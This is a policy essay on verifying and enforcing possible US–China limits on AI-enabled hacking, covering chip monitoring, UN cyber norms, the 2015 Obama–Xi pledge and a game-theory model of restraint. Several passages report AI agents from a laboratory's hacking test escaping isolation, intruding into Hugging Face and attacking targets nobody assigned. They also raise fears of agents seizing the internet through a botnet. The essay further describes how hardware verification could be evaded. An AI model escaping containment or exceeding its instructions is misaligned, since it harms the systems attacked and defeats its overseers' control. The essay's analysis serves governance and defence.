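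This part is easy for open-weight models. The institute can publish a digital fingerprint of the file it tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the developer releases the weights, anyone can compute their fingerprint and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the developer released the model it submitted, but not whether the developer kept a stronger version.

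That is the harder half of verification. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the task of checking declared uses of AI chips from the task of making sure there are no undeclared ones. They describe six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. Their scope is large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of AI chips running for months. Cyber-offence often needs much less, and that changes what the mechanisms can do:

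| Mechanism | Could it detect a secretly trained cyber model? | Could it detect secret use of a permitted model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A large training run on registered chips | Only if every chip logs its work and someone may examine the content | Basic features exist; use between rival states is a proposal |
| Devices that monitor traffic between chips | A large training run in a known data centre | Mostly no | Proposed |
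| Power meters and other sensors | A large training run in a known data centre | No | Sensors exist; reliable analysis does not |
| Physical inspection | Indirectly, through missing or undeclared chips | No | Possible now, if states allow it |
| Whistle-blowers | Yes, if someone involved speaks | Yes, but fewer people know | Ready to set up |
| Interviews with staff | Sometimes | Sometimes | Ready to set up |
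| National intelligence | Sometimes | Sometimes | In use |

Chip-based checks would give the most detail. A chip would keep a protected record of its work, and a trusted system would compare that record with what the operator had declared. But the two governments would have to trust the chipmakers, and operators might have to replace insecure chips. Separate devices would avoid some of these problems because engineers could add them to existing chips. During training, chips exchange huge amounts of data, so a device on the cables between them could compare the traffic with the declared job.

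Sensors help inspectors account for how a data centre's chips are used. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and runs for 30 days, giving 7.2 million chip-hours. Inspectors confirm what the chips were doing for 6.9 million of these. If training a forbidden model takes at least 2 million chip-hours, the unconfirmed 300,000 are too few to train one, so the data centre passes. Scher and Thiergart propose that a verifier confirm the declared work by rerunning parts of it on computers that both countries trust. No such shared facility exists, and they expect it to be hard to build.

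For cyber-offence, the 300,000 unexplained chip-hours are a serious gap. They are enough to run an eight-chip server for more than four years, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest test break-in used about $50 of computing. An army could run a great many attacks with a permitted model, and the computing used would still fall within the ledger's margin of error.

Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only very slowly with anything outside the group. The group could then produce text for users but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. This is a clever way to stop secret training, but it would not restrict a hacking agent, which also works by producing text, in the form of commands.

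Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if governments let them in. They would count the chips, install cameras and check later that nobody had moved any. New chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. A chip that answers a server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds, for example, cannot be in Shanghai. But a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the few factories that make them than search for hidden data centres, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many smaller sites. Counting chips does not show what they are being used for, so inspectors could detect a secret model only by finding that chips were missing.

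The most ambitious design combines several of these functions in a small processor attached to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests ways rival countries might come to trust such a device. One is to pass everything through two processors, each made by a different bloc, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Another is to thoroughly test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

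With only ten compromised devices, the chance falls to about 1%. That may be tolerable for an agreement about training frontier models, because ten chips cannot train one. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the monitored system, and that people could still get small amounts of unmonitored computing power. A stolen model running on a few ordinary chips is enough for cyber-offence. So is an open-weight model that someone has secretly retrained for hacking, which does not take a large training run.

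People can notice activity that meters don't detect. Training a frontier model in secret would involve many engineers, any of whom might report it through a protected channel. Inspectors could also question staff separately about what a cluster did in a given month and compare the answers. Baker and colleagues consider both methods simple and well precedented, but not certain to work, because success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A hacking unit may need only a few people, chosen for their discretion. Protecting a whistle-blower from an angry government is difficult in any country and probably harder in China.

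Intelligence agencies already look for rivals' secret programmes, and they don't need an agreement to do so. They can find a hidden model or operation, sometimes by luck, but it is hard to show anyone else the evidence without revealing how they got it. Baker and colleagues also list cyber intelligence among the methods. A government using it would be breaking into networks to help check a promise not to do so. If the boundary forbade every entry without the owner's consent, this form of verification would itself be a violation.

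A promise about how governments use AI is therefore almost impossible to verify with the methods listed, except through informants, spies and investigations after an attack. A promise not to train or release models above a threshold is more realistic, because inspectors might one day be able to detect a large secret training run, and a permitted model that is weak at hacking can do only limited harm if used in secret. This argument still applies to later models, but it is weaker than it would have been in 2024, because models that can attack well-defended systems already exist and some have no owner who can recall them.

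How soon the equipment could be ready depends as much on political will as on engineering. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they review need years of research, although they think one version of the attached processor could be ready in under two years. They add that physical access can often replace missing technology. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way round every obstacle they identified, but they expect that people will be able to defeat the technical layers until much more research and stress-testing is done.

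### What happens after a violation

Finding a violation achieves little without consequences. An agreement first needs a rule for when a state refuses inspection, because a government with something to hide is more likely to turn inspectors away than show them the evidence. Baker and colleagues note that other countries can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a breach. Inspectors then do not have to prove what the state refused to show them.

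In Beijing, IDAIS proposed that countries whose rules failed an international audit should lose market access. Each country would register its most capable models and large training runs, so that its regulator could see them and stop the distribution of dangerous models. Later in 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also called for independent audits.

Unlike ordinary market isolation, this penalty comes with conditions that the excluded country must meet to regain access. Under the IDAIS proposal, Moonshot would keep its customers if China regulated it well enough, whereas under the American measures of 2026 it could lose them because it is Chinese, even if it met every safety standard.

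The threat of losing market access should have some effect on companies that want foreign income, such as Moonshot. It would do little to a developer that gives its weights away and earns its money at home, and armies and intelligence agencies have no market access to lose. An audit of rules could also pass a country that has an excellent law but never applies it, so auditors would also need to look at test results.

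The larger doubt is whether the penalty would be credible against the United States or China. A country whose banks and hospitals run on American models could not easily exclude them, and the US government knows this. China could retaliate through its other exports. The penalty is credible mainly against mid-sized AI powers, unless a large group of countries acts together and at least one of the two big suppliers is willing to replace the other's products. That supplier would profit from a verdict against its rival, which is a good reason to have someone else decide the case.

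Chips could in theory enforce rules themselves, without court cases or trade sanctions. Aarne and Petrie describe attached processors that could block a forbidden job, or stop working unless an international body renewed their licence. But whoever controls the licence could also shut down a rival's computers in a crisis. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action, which protects China from a purely American decision but also gives it a veto over penalties against itself.

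A reward may be easier to agree on than a penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign customers used its chips, it could restrict particular uses instead of banning sales to whole countries. American companies would earn more, and China could buy chips it is now denied if it accepted monitors on them. This would require China to want those chips more than independence from American suppliers, and it currently appears to prefer its own chips. The United States would also have to sell to a rival while relying on monitors that nobody has yet tested against a determined state.

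## Why states rarely agree to limit cyber operations

Verification matters only once governments have made commitments, and they have made few on hacking, nearly all of them voluntary. The United States accused China of breaking the most specific one about three years after it was made. An agreement on AI cyber-offence would face the same obstacles, although AI makes some of them smaller.

### The UN norms

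Small groups of government experts did most of the UN's early work on state hacking. The first group met in 2004 and broke up a year later without a report. In 2013, a later group agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 non-binding norms for how states should behave. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, considers that round the most influential multilateral negotiation on the subject.

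Three of the norms are prohibitions. States should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts, intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or harm another country's computer emergency response teams, which help victims of hacking. The UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015) singled out the norm on critical infrastructure as an important recommendation. The other eight norms describe good conduct. States should cooperate on security, weigh all the evidence before blaming anyone, help one another pursue criminals and terrorists, respect human rights online, protect their own infrastructure, answer requests for help, keep supply chains trustworthy and encourage people to report software flaws.

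Some of the existing norms already fit AI. Under the norm on requests for help, a state should act on appropriate requests to stop malicious activity that comes from its territory and targets another state's critical infrastructure. If American test agents got into a hospital in Chengdu and China asked for help, the US government would be expected, though not legally bound, to help stop them. Negotiators of the US–China incident channel could start from the text of this norm.

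Other norms are hard to apply to AI, and none of the 11 forbids spying. One covers only attacks that a state "knowingly" allows, and the US government did not knowingly allow OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Another covers only intentional damage, and no state intends the damage when an agent exceeds its instructions. Under a third, reproduced in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021), states should try to prevent "the proliferation of malicious ICT [information and communications technology] tools and techniques". This applies to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro only if a model that also finds flaws for defenders counts as a malicious tool.

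Governments have not followed the norms well. In December 2023, during Russia's war in Ukraine, a cyberattack on Kyivstar, a telephone company serving more than half of Ukraine's population, reportedly disrupted banks and air-raid sirens. In *Governance of cyberspace and the malicious use of information and communications technology*, Pytlak blames a "growing accountability deficit" partly on the lack of consequences for such behaviour.

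The UN experts' next round of talks failed in 2017, when they could not agree on how international law applies to self-defence, countermeasures and sovereignty in cyberspace. Russia wanted new rules, while the United States argued that existing law was enough. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, called this disagreement a barrier to progress. The UN then moved the subject to working groups open to every member state. The last of these ran from 2021 to 2025, chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore.

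Its final report, which the members adopted by consensus, noted that large language models had made malicious activity easier, for example by generating malware, and stressed the security of AI systems and their training data. The European Union and several developing countries wanted to give AI threats priority. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that the United States and Israel opposed discussing AI in depth because they considered it outside the mandate of both the working group and its successor.

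That successor is the Global Mechanism, which UNIDIR describes as a permanent and open forum for discussions led by states. It held its first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The agenda covered threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for poorer countries, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. AI falls mainly to its thematic group on emerging threats and the effects of new technology. The mechanism has so far set no limit on AI.

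Governments do not agree on what a cyber threat is. In *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports an official view that the greatest danger is the use of the technology to undermine states' sovereignty and interfere in their internal affairs. That definition covers foreign news and political messages as well as hacking. A Western government could accept a limit on AI agents hacking hospitals, but not if the same agreement restricted what people may publish.

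### The Obama–Xi pledge

The most specific promise came from only two governments. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither the US nor the Chinese government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets and other confidential business information "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also agreed to respond to each other's requests for help with cybercrime and to hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year.

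The clause about intent made the deal possible. A Chinese agency could still steal the plans of a fighter aircraft for its air force, and an American agency could still read Chinese officials' email. The United States gave up little, because it said it did not steal secrets to benefit its companies anyway. China avoided sanctions that Washington had been preparing.

The security company FireEye tried to measure the effect. Its June 2016 report, *Red Line Drawn*, covered 262 network compromises since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. Of these, 182 affected American networks and the rest affected networks in 25 other countries. The number of active compromises fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

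The pledge cannot explain all of this decline, because FireEye dates its start to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. In May of that year the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, so exposure and the threat of punishment may have mattered more than the pledge. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which probably reduced hacking by officers for private profit. The hackers may also have become better at hiding. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so a change from many clumsy operations to a few careful ones would look like restraint. The pledge most likely reinforced a change that had several causes.

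The calm did not last, and in December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men over a hacking campaign that had reached more than 45 technology companies. American officials said that China had broken its word, which China denied. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, called cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property an "indispensable component" of China's programme to acquire foreign technology. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less good will to lose.

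Serious espionage that the 2015 pledge did not forbid continued. In May 2023, for example, a group that Pytlak describes as a Chinese proxy got into the email accounts of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It took an estimated 60,000 messages from ten State Department accounts.

Similar wording spread to a wider group, and Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018) mentions a G20 agreement against state-backed hacking for economic gain. That agreement would be of limited help in the distillation dispute, because the US agencies alleged only that Beijing was probably aware of the copying, not that it supported it. The accused companies also sent questions to a service open to customers, and nobody has settled whether that counts as theft.

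Britain and France tried a different approach in February 2024 with the Pall Mall Process, which concerns hacking tools that private firms sell to governments. One such tool is Predator, spyware from the Intellexa alliance. Amnesty International found that a customer used it in a 2023 campaign whose intended targets included UN officials, American senators and the president of Taiwan (summarised in Pytlak). In April 2025 more than 20 governments backed a voluntary code on buying and using such tools responsibly. The code regulates the trade in these tools without banning them. That approach might also suit AI models, although open-weight models have no seller who can vet buyers.

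### Why there is no cyber arms control

*Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018), by Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, gave four reasons why governments had not negotiated limits on cyber weapons as they had on nuclear weapons: states cannot measure one another's strength, predict the military effect of new technology, check compliance or easily punish a violation. AI changes each of these four obstacles.

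Inspectors cannot count cyber weapons as they count warheads, because the owner of a program can copy it at will. Many cyber weapons also work only against one particular target. Borghard and Lonergan thought the skill of the attackers was easier to measure, but they doubted that governments could limit it, partly because others had it too. AI weakens this objection a good deal. When the skill is in a model, testers can measure it, as AISI did with American and Chinese models in the summer of 2026, though it could not have tested Chinese military hackers in the same way. A country can still conceal its best model.

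AI makes it even harder for agreements to keep pace with technology. Borghard and Lonergan warned that events could overtake a cyber agreement "before the ink has even had time to dry". At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking task a model can complete would grow about 34-fold over two years of negotiation. The last UN working group took four years. A numerical threshold would therefore need a body that could revise it every few months. A rule that agents may not enter systems without the owner's permission would stay relevant for longer, since it does not depend on how capable the agents are.

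Compliance is hard to check without exposing secrets. Malicious software can be written almost anywhere, so a thorough inspector would need access to all of a government's networks and would learn their weaknesses. The alternative is to spy, but while a satellite can photograph a missile base from a distance, a spy has to break into a computer network to see inside it. The target cannot tell whether the intruder is checking compliance with a treaty, collecting ordinary intelligence or preparing an attack. AI adds an explanation that did not exist in 2018, which is that the intruder is a company's test agent that escaped without any government intending it. Officials who detect an intrusion now have to consider this innocent explanation too, and a government caught spying can use it as an excuse.

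Borghard and Lonergan also doubted that states could punish violations. A victim has to identify the attacker before it can retaliate, and it may not discover the attack until months later, when retaliation deters less. It is also hard to choose a proportionate physical or economic response to purely virtual damage.

### How AI affects attribution

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an attack. Investigators usually start with technical traces, such as rented servers, code that resembles earlier malware, and the hours when the intruder was active. They compare these with the habits of known groups. Intelligence agencies may add intercepted messages or an informant's report. A government then decides whether it is sure enough to accuse another state in public, and whether making the accusation is worth revealing how it knows. It also has to persuade others. Borghard and Lonergan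 note that countries differ widely in their ability to do this work, so a partner in a treaty may have to take an accusation on trust.

AI agents make several of the clues used to identify attackers less reliable, because they can write new code for each victim and work at any hour. Two hostile states and a criminal gang may all use the same downloaded model, so an intrusion that looks like the work of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not necessarily come from China. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware called LameHug, which used a language model to write its commands once it was on a victim's computer. The investigators attributed it to APT28, a group backed by Russia, but the model was Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the malware reached it through Hugging Face, an American company.

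That case also shows that attribution can still succeed, because attackers leave traces besides the model. Closed models may even make attribution easier, because the developer sees every request. Anthropic could report on the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers ran it through Claude. OpenAI likewise identified its own models as the Hugging Face intruders, whereas a human hacker's employer rarely volunteers that information.

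An agreement that relied on attribution would work tolerably for closed models with honest, attentive developers, and poorly for open models. The most skilled attackers would have good reason to choose an open model or run a stolen one privately. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role* warns that attacks with AI could lead governments to blame the wrong state and escalate by mistake. The danger is greatest when an automated defence responds before a person has looked at the evidence.

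### Dual use, private owners and spying

Arms control is simplest when an object has only one purpose and only governments own it. Hacking skill is harder to limit because defenders need it too and private companies have much of it.

Private ownership of offensive capability has changed since 2018. That year, Borghard and Lonergan observed in *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain* that many states, and some non-state actors, were roughly equal in offensive ability, which made each of them more afraid of falling behind. A small team with ordinary computers could write good malware, and no government could keep track of all such teams. In contrast, only a few companies can train a frontier model, which takes thousands of chips. Two governments have authority over most of these companies, so they could impose limits before a model is released, which would have been impractical for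 handwritten malware. They lose this advantage once someone publishes or steals the model's weights.

Espionage is a harder obstacle to overcome because governments want to keep doing it. They use it to learn what rivals intend, and sometimes to avoid a war. AI reduces the work involved by automating the search for ways into a network and the reading of stolen data. Any state that accepted a complete ban on unauthorised entry would give up this intelligence while suspecting that others had not. The Obama–Xi pledge and the UN norms did not prohibit ordinary spying, and an agreement on AI cyber-offence will probably have to permit it too.

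Writers disagree about whether these obstacles are decisive. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (2018) points out that nuclear arms control was difficult too, while Burgers and Robinson's *Keep Dreaming* (2018) rejects cyber arms control as a viable policy. Both articles appeared before AI models could hack. That development has strengthened the case for arms control on measurement but weakened it on speed.

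### Confidence-building as a substitute

Borghard and Lonergan recommended confidence-building measures, which make a country's intentions clearer without limiting its weapons. Their model was the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to give 21 days' notice of military exercises of more than 25,000 troops near their borders, so that neighbours did not mistake them for an invasion. By 2011, the states had tightened the terms to 42 days' notice of exercises with as few as 9,000 troops.

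Borghard and Lonergan acknowledged that such measures are hard to carry over to cyberspace. They quoted the scholar Herbert Lin, who wrote that cyberspace has nothing like a large troop movement to announce. Lin added that cyber forces can deploy with few visible signs, and that intent may be the only difference between a forbidden attack and permitted espionage.

AI testing has created a kind of cyber activity that can be announced in advance. When a laboratory runs hundreds of agents in a hacking test, it knows the date, the model and the addresses from which traffic would come if the isolation failed. It could file these details with a government office before the test, to be opened only if something went wrong. If an agent then appeared in a foreign hospital's network, the office could match the address to the test within minutes. The notice would reveal very little about the laboratory,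 and spy agencies would not have to give any.

Measures such as hotlines do not stop a government that has decided to attack. The United States and Russia set up a hotline for cyber incidents in 2013. Barack Obama used it in the autumn of 2016 to tell Vladimir Putin that the laws of armed conflict apply in cyberspace. Russian hackers penetrated a small number of American state election systems that year, but nobody has established publicly whether they did so before or after the message.

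### When does restraint pay?

A simple model from game theory shows how detection, punishment and time interact. Two governments promise not to do some kind of hacking. In each of many rounds, each government either keeps the promise or secretly breaks it. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. A government that cheats gets 5 in that round. Once the other finds out, the agreement collapses for good and both get 1 in every later round. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

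Future rounds count for less than the present one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 times the same payoff now, one in the round after that is worth 0.81 times as much, and so on. The discount can also represent a 10% chance, every round, that the relationship ends for some unrelated reason. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, so a government that always keeps the promise and receives 3 in every round can expect 30.

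Now let p be the chance that the other side detects cheating in any given round, and let C be the total value of cheating until caught. The cheat collects 5 now. In the next round, with probability p, it faces a collapsed agreement worth 10. Otherwise it is back where it started, with C still ahead of it:

C = 5 + 0.9 × [10p + (1 − p)C]

Collecting the terms in C gives:

C = (5 + 9p) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9p)

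Restraint is worthwhile when its value, 30, is at least C, the value of cheating. Multiplying both sides by the denominator of C gives 3 + 27p ≥ 5 + 9p, or 18p ≥ 2, so the chance of detection, p, must be at least 1/9, or about 11% per round. Cheating is worth 50 if detection is impossible, in which case nobody should keep the promise, and only 14 if detection is certain.

This result is encouraging in one respect, because detection does not have to be close to certain. If a round lasts three months, an 11% chance of detection per round gives about a 38% chance of catching a persistent cheat within a year. Security companies and intelligence agencies might achieve that for a large campaign of commercial theft against dozens of firms, which is the kind of cheating they had to detect under the 2015 pledge. They are much less likely to achieve it for a small unit running a permitted model in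 a locked room.

False accusations make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose there is a 5% chance each round that one government wrongly concludes the other has cheated, and the agreement collapses. Keeping the promise is then worth only about 24 instead of 30, because an honest government may be punished anyway. To deter cheating, the chance that it brings the agreement down must now be about 21% per round, almost double the level needed without false accusations. Each extra percentage point of false accusations raises that requirement by two percentage points. Even if neither government cheats, the agreement lasts only 20 rounds on average.

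One remedy is to end the punishment after a set time. If both sides return to restraint after five rounds, a mistake does much less harm, but the deterrent against cheating is also weaker. Without any false accusations, the required chance of detection rises to about 27%. Governments can escape this trade-off only by improving their evidence, for instance by asking for a laboratory's logs before they accuse anyone.

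A fast AI race may also raise the reward for cheating, because a few months of secret work on a better hacking model brings a lead that matters in other areas. It reduces the value of future cooperation too, since the current agreement may be irrelevant once the next generation of models appears.

| Change to the basic game | Lowest chance of detection per round at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
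| None | 11% |
| False accusations in 5% of rounds | 21% |
| Punishment lasts only five rounds | 27% |
| Cheating pays 9 instead of 5 | 33% |
| Discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.7 | 43% |

If the discount factor falls below 0.5, a government never does better in this game by showing restraint, even when detection is certain. The model leaves out the worst case, in which one government cheats and gains so large a lead that the other can no longer punish it. Some American and Chinese officials appear to fear this outcome with AI, which may explain why they are more cautious than they would need to be in the basic game.

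The game also treats each government as a single player with a clear view of its own conduct. In practice, a military unit or a contractor may break a promise that the president intends to keep, and a laboratory using AI agents could break it by accident.

### Who may slow down, and by how much?

The argument about the race became unusually public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gave two reasons: AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a group of agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had attacked targets that nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

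The plan has three steps. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. It committed to this step immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

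Amodei thinks American companies should slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese competitors allows. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him agreeing with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". In this view, Chinese projects would take the safety risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if they succeeded, China could dominate democracies militarily. The essay therefore calls for Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

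The argument behind this combination is consistent. In an interview with Schneider in February 2025, Amodei said that if the two countries were level, it would make sense for both to keep pushing ahead with the technology, given its economic and military value. A country with a lead has room to be careful. Anthropic has argued more broadly that democracies should set the rules for AI and that their advantage in computing power lets them do so. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, though that does not make the argument wrong.

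Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks what a lead consists of. A higher test score matters only if it lets one country do something the other cannot prevent, such as disabling weapons through a network. Bauschard also finds a contradiction in the essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that a Chinese system would obey the Chinese government. The criticism is fair, although both dangers could be real at different times or in different systems.

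The Trump administration is reluctant to add limits because it believes that the United States is winning and that a lead is the best defence. Trump posted repeatedly about winning the AI race in the week of the essay, and *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) supports that view. The position has some force because an American laboratory that slows down does so in public, where journalists and courts can hold it to its word, whereas a Chinese military programme could continue unseen. In the terms of the game, the American government thinks its chance of detecting Chinese cheating is too low. It also inherits an older American view that existing international law covers hacking by states. The position's weakness is that a lead in AI did not protect Hugging Face from an American laboratory's agents.

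Beijing read Amodei's essay as an attempt at containment. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), which adds that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal post as though it were White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while proposing measures to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

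Xiang identifies the main difficulty with any deal that preserves a lead. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to the country in front but only 1.5 to the one behind, because the agreement locks in its disadvantage. If cheating is still worth 5 and collapse 1, the follower risks little by cheating and could gain a lot. It will comply only if its chance of being caught is at least 78% per round. Peter Salib (2026) similarly argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to obtain a mutual one.

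Such a threat makes refusing less attractive to China without improving the agreement itself, and it could start a trade war that would make both governments value the future less. An agreement that limited hacking skills in both countries but let Chinese laboratories catch up in civilian uses would be easier to keep. It would also be harder to write, because the same training improves both civilian and hacking skills.

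### Narrow deals between rivals

Some analysts think the two governments can set aside the question of who is ahead. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, did not expect the September talks to produce an AI treaty. But it thought shared concern about losing control of AI models was reason enough to discuss how to moderate the pace of development, and that it would be "far more foolish" not to try. Sun Chenghao similarly argues that the incident channel requires shared vulnerability, not trust.

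Rival states do sometimes reach security agreements. Sceptics can cite a Cold War adage, which The Cipher Brief's *Why Cyber Norms are Dumb and Serve Russian Interests* repeats: "When relations are bad, you don't want arms control", and when they are good, you don't need it. But the states that signed the Helsinki Final Act were still rivals, and they agreed to notify each other of military exercises because neither alliance wanted a war by accident.

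States might agree to limit cyber operations against the financial system. Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment argued in a 2018 article, summarised by Nextgov, that governments could not risk making people and companies distrust that system. China and the United States both hold assets whose value depends on accurate bank records, so either could easily damage its own savings by corrupting the other's records. North Korea, which funds weapons programmes by stealing cryptocurrency, has much less to lose from such damage and would be a poor candidate for the same agreement.

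Isolating hacking tests is an even better subject for agreement. A government that secretly let its laboratories skip the precautions would save them some engineering work but gain almost no military advantage. If the payoff from cheating is 3.2 instead of 5, restraint becomes the better choice once the chance of detection reaches about 1% per round, and escaped agents tend to get noticed. An agreement on isolation would not restrict espionage or determine who leads in AI. Governments could also agree to warn each other when an agent escapes, as the United States has already proposed.
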